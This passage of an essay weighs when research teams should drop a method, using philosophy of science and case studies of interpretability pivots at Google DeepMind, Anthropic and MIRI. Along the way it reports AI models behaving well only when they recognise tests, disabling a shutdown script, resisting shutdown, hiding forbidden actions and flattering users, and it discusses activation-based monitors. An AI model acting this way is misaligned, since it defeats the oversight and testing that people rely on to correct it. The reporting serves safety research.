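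Adjusting the protective belt after a failure is legitimate, but the adjustments have to lead to new predictions that succeed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Imre Lakatos* defines a programme as progressive if it makes new predictions that its rivals do not, and some of those predictions come true. A programme is degenerating if it predicts nothing new or its new predictions keep failing. One of Lakatos's favourite examples of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet, which Newton's theory predicted 72 years in advance.

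Suppose an SAE loses a comparison and the team blames its training data. The team makes progress in Lakatos's sense if it predicts that a retrained SAE will win on a named task and the retrained SAE then wins. If the team only explains why the original task was unsuitable, it has protected its core assumptions without learning anything.

Lakatos also described how researchers can keep busy while drifting away from their original problem. He accused the philosopher Rudolf Carnap of starting with how evidence supports scientific theories and ending with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. He thought that in extreme cases researchers solve only problems they created themselves. A team can check for this by listing its current problems and crossing out those that would not exist without its tool. An SAE team, for example, would cross out feature absorption.

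Lakatos is much less helpful on when to stop. He wrote in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* that criticism should not kill a programme quickly and that one must "treat budding programmes leniently". He also wanted scientists to eliminate some programmes under objectively defined conditions, but he set no deadline for a struggling programme to recover. Paul Feyerabend objected, in an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970), that if scientists may wait for a recovery, they may always wait a little longer. Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary* illustrates the difficulty with a scientist who can't tell a lull from real decline.

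A programme judged to be degenerating can still recover, and one example is embarrassing for Lakatos's own side. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's active help, judged that the programme explaining IQ differences between groups by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn showed that scores had risen greatly between generations of the same families. Heredity could not explain this rise, and the environmental programme took the lead.

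Lakatos held that a scientist may rationally stay with a degenerating programme but must not deny its poor record, and that journals and funders may refuse to support it. This is reasonable for a lone scholar, but a team leader still has to decide whether the team should continue. The team has to set its own deadline, for example by requiring two successful predictions on named tasks within a year.

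### Pursuing a tool without relying on it

Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes accepting a research tradition from pursuing it, two decisions that scientists often merge. Scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but they may pursue another if it is solving problems at a faster rate. So a team could use linear probes to monitor a deployed model and still have two people working on SAEs.

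Laudan's suggestion is the most practical of the philosophers', since it removes the pressure to declare a tool either a success or a failure. But the rate of progress can mislead, because a new method often improves quickly from a low start, and a team can choose a measure on which it improves. For years SAEs made steady progress on reconstruction error, which was little evidence that they were becoming useful. A team that follows Laudan should measure the rate of progress on a downstream task.

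### Why a field should not switch all at once

A decision that is right for one team may be wrong if every team makes it. Philip Kitcher showed this in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) with a simple model, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose ten researchers are working on a problem that they could solve by either of two methods. If all ten use the better method, they have a 60% chance of success. The last two add little, so eight would have a 58% chance. Two people using the weaker method would have a 10% chance. If the methods succeed or fail independently, splitting the group raises the chance that at least one works to

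1 − 0.42 × 0.90 = 0.62

Kitcher noticed that ambition can produce such a split without a planner. Someone working alone on the weaker method might have a 7% chance of getting all the credit, which is better than a 60% chance of getting a tenth of it by joining the stronger method.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) studies what happens when researchers learn from one another's results. If everyone sees the same discouraging evidence, they may all drop a good method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most researchers abandoned it after a large 1954 study found no bacteria in stomach samples, and it returned only in the 1980s.

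Suppose a new method succeeds in 60% of trials and the old one in 50%. Five groups each run three trials of the new method. If they pool the results and drop the method when fewer than eight of the fifteen trials succeed, they have a 21% chance of abandoning the better method. If each group looks only at its own trials and drops the method when fewer than two succeed, the chance that all five drop it is only 0.5%. But deciding separately also protects bad methods. If the new method succeeds in only 40% of trials, at least one group will keep it 89% of the time.

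Zollman found the same trade-off. Groups that shared less information were more likely to reach the right answer eventually, but they took longer. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that sharing less helps mainly when the methods are hard to tell apart. A field that expects to need answers soon may also prefer to share more, because it is faster.

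Kitcher and Zollman give better advice to funders than to teams. Even if somebody should keep working on a tool, a particular team needs to know how many others are doing so before it decides whether to stay. One team's departure changes little if twenty groups are training SAEs, but it may end the line of research if only two are.

### How much one loss should change the team's mind

Probability theory provides a way to avoid both giving up too early and never giving up. Suppose a team thinks there is a 30% chance that its tool is transformative, meaning that it will eventually make important new work possible. Otherwise the tool is ordinary. The team expects a transformative tool to lose a given comparison 40% of the time, because it is still immature, and an ordinary one to lose 90% of the time. After one loss, the chance that the tool is transformative is

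(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.12 / 0.75 = 16%

Another independent loss lowers it to 8%, and a third to about 4%:

(0.3 × 0.4³) / (0.3 × 0.4³ + 0.7 × 0.9³) = 3.6%

Before the test, the team should write down its estimates that a transformative tool would lose 40% of the time and any other tool 90%. This makes it harder to argue after a loss that even a great tool would have lost, an argument that would also make a win less informative. If a transformative tool loses 80% of early comparisons, one loss lowers the probability that this tool is transformative only from 30% to 28%, but a win would have raised it only to 46%, compared with 72% under the original estimates.

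The figure of 4% also assumes that the three losses are independent. Often they are not. Three comparisons may all use the same badly trained dictionary, in which case they are closer to one loss reported three times. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the dictionary is so bad that any tool would lose every comparison with it. To keep the overall rates at 40% and 90%, a transformative tool with a good dictionary must lose one time in seven, and an ordinary tool six times in seven. The chance of three losses is then

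transformative: 0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)³ = 0.302

ordinary: 0.3 + 0.7 × (6/7)³ = 0.741

and the probability that the tool is transformative falls only to 15%, barely lower than after a single loss.

The team's best next step is to remove the suspected cause and test again. If it trains a dictionary it knows is good and the tool loses again, the probability drops from 15% to 3%. If the tool wins, the probability rises to 51%. One test with the suspected cause removed is therefore worth more than several tests that leave it in place.

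### When a small chance is still worth a small team

Even a 4% chance can justify some work if the potential benefit is large. Suppose a transformative tool would be worth 500 researcher-years to the field. Three people working for two years would use six researcher-years and have a 50% chance of making a transformative tool work. Twelve people over the same period would use 24 researcher-years and have an 80% chance. The table gives the expected benefit of each option in researcher-years.

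| Independent losses | Chance the tool is transformative | Three people (cost 6) | Twelve people (cost 24) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 75 | 120 | Twelve people |
| 1 | 16% | 40 | 64 | Twelve people |
| 3 | 4% | 10 | 16 | Three people |
| 4 | 1.6% | 4 | 6 | Nobody |

These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever each extra person adds less than the one before. When evidence counts against a tool, an agenda should usually shrink the team working on it before ending the work. The calculation also gives a stopping point, which Lakatos never did, because after a fourth independent loss even a team of three is no longer justified.

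An enthusiast could avoid that stopping point by claiming that the tool would be worth 50,000 researcher-years instead of 500, so the team should set the tool's value in advance along with the other figures. The team should also ask whether the same three people could work on a different high-risk project with better odds. An expected benefit of ten researcher-years for six researcher-years of work is a poor use of their time if another project offers twenty.

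### Signs that favour continuing

A loss is less discouraging if the team can identify the cause and fix it. The diagnosis has to be testable, because nearly every losing method could do better with more data or computing power. If the cause is a shortage of data, performance should rise steadily as the team adds data at small scale. Krizhevsky and colleagues had similar evidence by 2012, when their results had kept improving as they enlarged the network and trained it for longer. For most of the previous twenty years, even researchers with the right diagnosis could not have fixed the cause, because the labelled images and processors they needed did not exist. A team in that position can shelve its tool, write down what would have to change, such as a tenfold fall in training costs, and test again when it does.

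A shrinking gap between the tool and the baseline is another good sign, but only if the gap is on course to close. Suppose a tuned baseline scores 80, and successive yearly versions of the tool score 50, 60 and 66. The gap has fallen from 30 points to 14. But the yearly gain has fallen too, from 10 points to 6. If each gain is 60% of the one before, the remaining gains add up to

3.6 + 2.2 + 1.3 + … = 9

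and the tool will level off at 75. The team should also retune the baseline each year, since part of the progress may come from changes, such as better data, that would help both methods.

The most convincing sign that a team should persist after a loss is a new prediction that succeeds on a task nobody used to develop the tool. Such a success counts as progress in Lakatos's sense and also raises the probability that the tool is transformative. With the original figures, a win is six times as likely for a transformative tool as for an ordinary one, so a win after three independent losses would raise that probability from 4% to 18%. The calculation holds only if the team counts every prediction it made, including the ones that failed.

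### Sunk costs and careers

The years a team has already spent on a tool are a sunk cost. Continuing won't recover them, so they should not affect the decision, but people often let them. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985), Arkes and Blumer arranged for a theatre to sell season tickets at full price to some customers and at a discount to others, chosen at random. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price attended 4.1 plays on average, and those with discounts attended 3.3, although the plays were the same and neither group could get its money back. The difference disappeared in the second half, which suggests that a past payment influences people less over time.

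People seem more inclined to persist with a failing choice when they made it themselves. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between parts of an imaginary company. Students whose own earlier choice had gone badly gave it more new money than students who had inherited the same bad choice. The subjects were students with imaginary money, so the size of the effect in a research lab is uncertain. Still, a team can easily let someone who did not choose the tool decide whether to continue with it.

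Scientists' careers also depend on their methods. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to areas of biology and medicine after a leading researcher died unexpectedly early. The researcher's collaborators published less in the area, while outsiders published more, and the outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. This suggests that a prominent person's presence can discourage others from trying something different, though it doesn't show that the leading researchers were wrong.

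Career pressure can also make people quit too soon. After the conference rejected LeCun's paper, young researchers had a good reason to avoid neural networks, whatever they thought of the method's prospects. A team leader can reduce both pressures by giving as much credit for a careful negative result as for a positive one, and by promising people a place on the next project if this one ends.

Past work can still matter to the decision if it makes future work faster. A team that has trained dictionaries, software and experienced staff may be able to run the next decisive test in a month, while a newcomer would need a year. That is a good reason to run the test, but the team should count only the time it will save from now on.

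## How have alignment teams decided to continue or change course?

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI alignment, have each publicly cut back a method or goal that was once central to their work. Google DeepMind has done so twice. The table compares the four decisions.

| Decision | Main evidence | Threshold set beforehand | Dropped | Kept |
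|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, March 2025 | Several lost comparisons and few clear wins | A loose one, without numbers | Most basic research on SAEs | SAEs as a debugging tool |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Lessons from past projects | None stated | Near-complete reverse-engineering as the main goal | Work on model internals, tied to tasks |
| Anthropic, December 2026 | New safety needs, and the difficulty of the old goal | A broad goal for 2027 | Full understanding as the main focus | Basic science of how models think and generalise |
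| MIRI, December 2020 | Senior staff's view that progress was too slow | None stated | Its largest research push | Older theoretical work and some rescue attempts |

### Google DeepMind cuts back on SAEs

Google DeepMind's interpretability team first changed course after its SAE probes did worse than a linear probe at detecting harmful requests. Smith and colleagues found this result disheartening but did not think it justified a change by itself. By then, other groups had also reported poor results for SAEs on probing, steering and unlearning. Most successes measured against clear baselines were on niche tasks.

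The team gave more weight to the shortage of successes than to any one failure. Nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best, so a failure might only mean that researchers had picked the wrong task. But if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not have been so hard to find tasks on which they clearly did better.

This reasoning is sound if people had looked hard enough and the losses were fairly independent. The losses were only partly independent, because the two main detection studies shared researchers and, like AxBench, relied mainly on Google's Gemma 2 models. Poor public dictionaries for those models could have caused several of the losses.

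The team hoped the SAE would beat the baseline, but would also have taken it as a good sign if the SAE came close while working in a different way. They didn't define "close", so an enthusiast could have been encouraged that extra training on chat data closed about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also thought the field's large investment in SAEs made most sense if SAEs might transform the rest of interpretability. Once that looked unlikely, they suspected the field had over-invested. The team kept SAEs for investigating unexplained model behaviour and finding faults in datasets, but turned to comparing models before and after training, studying model organisms of deception, and interpreting models that reason at length before they answer.

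Smith and colleagues advised anyone who stayed with SAEs to spend much less effort on the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, and instead to take a known flaw, work out its cause, and check that a proposed fix removes it. The team would consider returning to SAEs if it saw an important and tractable research direction, or significant progress on the core problems. Those conditions are too loose for an outsider to tell whether anyone has met them. For example, the Matryoshka design had already made what the team called substantial strides on absorption, and that was not enough. But the team had a reason to be vague, since its members found it extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one.

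### The pragmatic strategy

In December 2025 the same team announced that it had also given up its larger goal of reverse-engineering neural networks almost completely. Its new aim was to work directly on problems that matter for a good outcome from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. Google DeepMind called this approach pragmatic interpretability.

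Its main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on prompts that suggested a test and on prompts that suggested a real user. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

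The steering method was crude. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes it as subtracting the difference between a single pair of prompts. SAEs did not beat it, although in 2024 the team would have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to steer a model away from such an abstract concept. The subtracted direction may have included concepts related to misalignment, in which case the steering itself caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doubts this but considers it important to check.

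Under the new strategy, a focused project starts with a "North Star", a goal that would clearly help if achieved but that nobody can test yet, such as stopping future models from recognising tests. The team then picks a proxy task, an objective test on current models that should track progress toward that goal. A proxy task is similar to a downstream task but must also serve a stated goal. It differs from a proxy metric such as reconstruction error, for which the team could find no North Star. Researchers should ask whether success on the task would convince them that they had made progress toward the goal. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a benchmark without detecting any strategic lies.

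Exploratory projects start from curiosity, but the team limits the time spent on them. Researchers choose a promising setting, such as the records of Gemini 3's training, and follow whatever looks interesting. After about two weeks, they look for a task that can test whether they have found something true and useful. If they can't find one, they may extend the project once, again for a fixed time, and otherwise should drop it. The team calls two weeks ambitious and allows longer for slow work such as designing new architectures.

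Researchers may choose the task after they have the insight. This suits exploration, but the result still needs a confirmatory test before anyone uses it to make staffing decisions.

The team's remaining rule is to try the simplest method first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it finished solving maths problems, even when it was told to allow the shutdown. The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they didn't need to examine its activations. However, Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer prompt, so confusion may not explain every case.

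In a companion post, the Google DeepMind team sets out what it hopes to achieve. If a model puts a security flaw into important monitoring code, for instance, its developers need to know whether it was scheming or confused, because the right responses are very different. Interpretability researchers could gather evidence on that one incident. This is much easier than proving that a model is aligned, which would require ruling out bad intentions everywhere. The team also proposes using probes to build monitors that take little compute, and comparing a model before and after safety training to see what changed.

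This plan still uses SAEs to generate hypotheses. The post cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who ran several chatbots' answers through an open model, examined the results with SAEs, and found that Grok 4 was unusually cautious. Like Peng and colleagues, Nanda thinks SAEs are good at discovery but perform worse than simple methods when the concept is known. The later auditing experiments suggest that SAEs are less good at discovery than this view implies.

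### Anthropic moves toward near-term safety work

Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Over the previous year, the team had moved toward research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives several reasons, most of which concern new needs.

Developers may become less able to catch problems by reading what a model writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes monitors that read activations directly more urgent. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and explaining such an incident often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic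 also wants to predict how training will affect a model's behaviour in new situations, since its alignment training often generalises poorly.

The old goal, a complete account of a model's mechanisms, had also proved hard to reach, while tools that translate activations into text, such as natural language autoencoders, were improving. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such tools, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

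This decision differs from Google DeepMind's first one because a team can reasonably leave a method that is improving if more urgent work comes along. Other teams can also learn less about the method from this decision, because Anthropic might have continued its old agenda for years if the safety needs had not grown, and Lindsey doesn't say how much each reason mattered.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that the company wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. This goal has a date but no definition of "reliably" or "most", so the team could not use it to decide when to change course.

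Anthropic continues to do basic research, with more of it on models' thinking at a higher level than individual components. It lists recent studies of a mental "workspace" that holds thoughts absent from the model's output, and of how emotion concepts affect the model's behaviour. The team also studies how models generalise from their training.

### MIRI says that its research push failed

In 2017 MIRI began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to align and would not depend on gradient descent, which trains neural networks by gradually adjusting their weights. This agenda had little to do with interpreting existing networks. By the end of 2019 MIRI saw steady progress but was disappointed by the concrete results.

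A year later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, said the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, another senior researcher, still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. Soares did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory.

His main evidence was the pace of the research. MIRI's leaders believed that AGI might arrive before the research was ready, so even a sound approach could be too slow to help. Most older sciences have no such deadline. Someone with a promising but slow theory of ulcers can leave it for the next generation to finish, but an alignment team that expects dangerous AI within ten years gains little from a method that needs thirty.

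Some staff left MIRI, some tried to rescue the project, and some moved to other experiments. MIRI acknowledged that the rescue attempt took time away from finding a better plan. It did not adopt its rivals' methods because it remained pessimistic about most of them. It also continued other theoretical work, including infra-Bayesianism, a framework for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered.

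The statement was unusually frank about the outcome, but outsiders could learn little from it because MIRI kept most of the research private by default. They couldn't check whether the theory was at fault or take over a promising part of the work.

MIRI later moved further from research. In 2023 it adopted policy, communications and research as its objectives, and it explained in its 2024 strategy update that it expected the first two to take priority. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, while public interest after the release of ChatGPT had made government action seem more achievable.

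### Should researchers still aim for full understanding?

The commenter who objected to Google DeepMind's strategy by citing Newton and Darwin also worried that researchers who think only about what will produce results within ten years may settle for small improvements. The commenter feared, too, that newcomers may give up on understanding intelligence before they know what the attempt involves. Others in the discussion replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely expect such work to reduce the risk from AI substantially. One person replied that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries safety researchers.

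Google DeepMind's team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected exploration, though its members disagree about how much of it to do. The team wants some researchers to keep exploring, but expects that too many will choose such work anyway because they enjoy it. It thinks persisting with a great idea is easier than identifying one. The argument depends on how many people are already doing each kind of work, and the team admits it can't easily tell whether too many are pursuing ambitious reverse-engineering. That approach still has backers, including Goodfire, which is betting on neurons.

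A related objection is that work on current models may be useless for later ones. testingthewaters recalls that part of the original case for reverse-engineering networks was that it would help anticipate safety problems in future models. Google DeepMind replies that, if AGI comes soon, the first dangerous systems will probably resemble current language models. It adds that much current interpretability work already fails to carry over to new models, so choosing a more fundamental topic doesn't guarantee lasting value.

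Lindsey's team had already taken a position between the two before Anthropic's announcement. According to Google DeepMind, his researchers explore freely until they understand a behaviour, then use an objective task as a final check, and are wary of relying on tasks before then. The team produced the Sonnet 4.5 work, the best example Google DeepMind gives, so useful research clearly doesn't require a fixed task from the start. Google DeepMind regards the team as unusually good at exploration and doesn't expect most researchers to do as well without firmer limits.

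Leaving an agenda early can also waste what people have learned. Some of MIRI's staff left because the new direction didn't suit their skills, and a critic of MIRI's later move into policy feared that it would discourage others from technical research while achieving little politically. Google DeepMind argues that interpretability researchers' skills carry over to other safety problems. This seems right for people who can train probes and design careful experiments, but less clearly so for detailed knowledge of why particular dictionaries fail, which a team can lose within a year or two unless someone writes it down. Smith and colleagues wrote theirs down, including results they thought too slight for a paper.

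Some sceptics think the field changed course too late. In response to the December 2025 announcement, one longtime critic wrote that interpretability's disappointing results had been entirely foreseeable and that admiration for a few leading researchers had kept the approach dominant. He had published his doubts years earlier, so his criticism is more than hindsight, though he may have been right partly by luck.

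Others think such critics underrate what interpretability has achieved. Potts (2025) gives several examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. In 2013, a method for showing what an image network responds to helped Zeiler and Fergus build a better network. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated patterns, led to improvements in a rival type of network. Potts adds that people once dismissed neural networks, number theory and information theory as irrelevant.

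The list of dismissed fields is weak evidence because it leaves out those that never recovered. The improvements are better evidence, but they support interpretability as a whole much more than SAEs in particular. Potts also defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis of a network. That may be a fair use of the word, but it means that nearly every advance in AI will owe something to the field.

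Potts agrees with the sceptics about safety more than his title suggests. When a version of GPT-4o began flattering users to an extreme degree, people noticed from its behaviour, found the causes through informal analysis, and fixed them by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no study of its internals helped. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story. If he had to stake his livelihood on judging a model's risk, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, but would also invest in interpretability for when such tests stopped working.

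The Sonnet 4.5 case, which Google DeepMind publicised four months later, is close to the story Potts was missing. Behavioural testing had stopped working, and changing the model's activations partly restored it. The case supports his belief that interpretability can help with safety. It also supports the pragmatists, because the method did not require a full account of how the model worked.

### What the decisions lacked

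Unlike researchers who register a clinical trial, none of these teams had said publicly in advance which result would decide whether they continued. This may have delayed Google DeepMind by several months. Nanda says he did not learn much from the first half of 2024, when his team was improving reconstruction scores without asking what SAEs could do. If the team had decided in January that SAEs must help with a specific task by June, it would probably have asked that question sooner.

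The teams also gathered their evidence informally. Smith and colleagues weighed the studies they knew about, with no stated rule for which ones to include. In the fluid-equation case, McGreivy and Hakim searched for every relevant paper and judged each by the same conditions. A similar search in early 2025 might well have led Google DeepMind to the same decision, but it would have reduced the risk of giving too much weight to recent losses or to losses by close colleagues.

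Each team judged its own work. Experience in neuroscience suggests that this is risky even when everyone is honest. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a study in which research groups got different results from the same brain-imaging data and the same question. A team facing a big decision could give its results to two outside groups and ask each for a recommendation. The teams deserve some credit for publishing conclusions that went against their own earlier work, since people who have spent years on a method are more likely to judge it too kindly than too harshly.

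The replacement strategies have not been put through the kind of test that SAEs failed. Google DeepMind believes that the pragmatic approach has already proved more promising, but its evidence is mainly selected case studies and the team's general experience. A fairer comparison would count all the projects begun under each strategy, including those dropped after two weeks, and how many of them produced something that people outside the team used.

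Anthropic's change would be the easiest to check. The window of 6 to 18 months after the announcement is June 2027 to June 2028. The team could list now the safety decisions it expects its tools to influence by then, and later ask the people who made those decisions whether the tools mattered.
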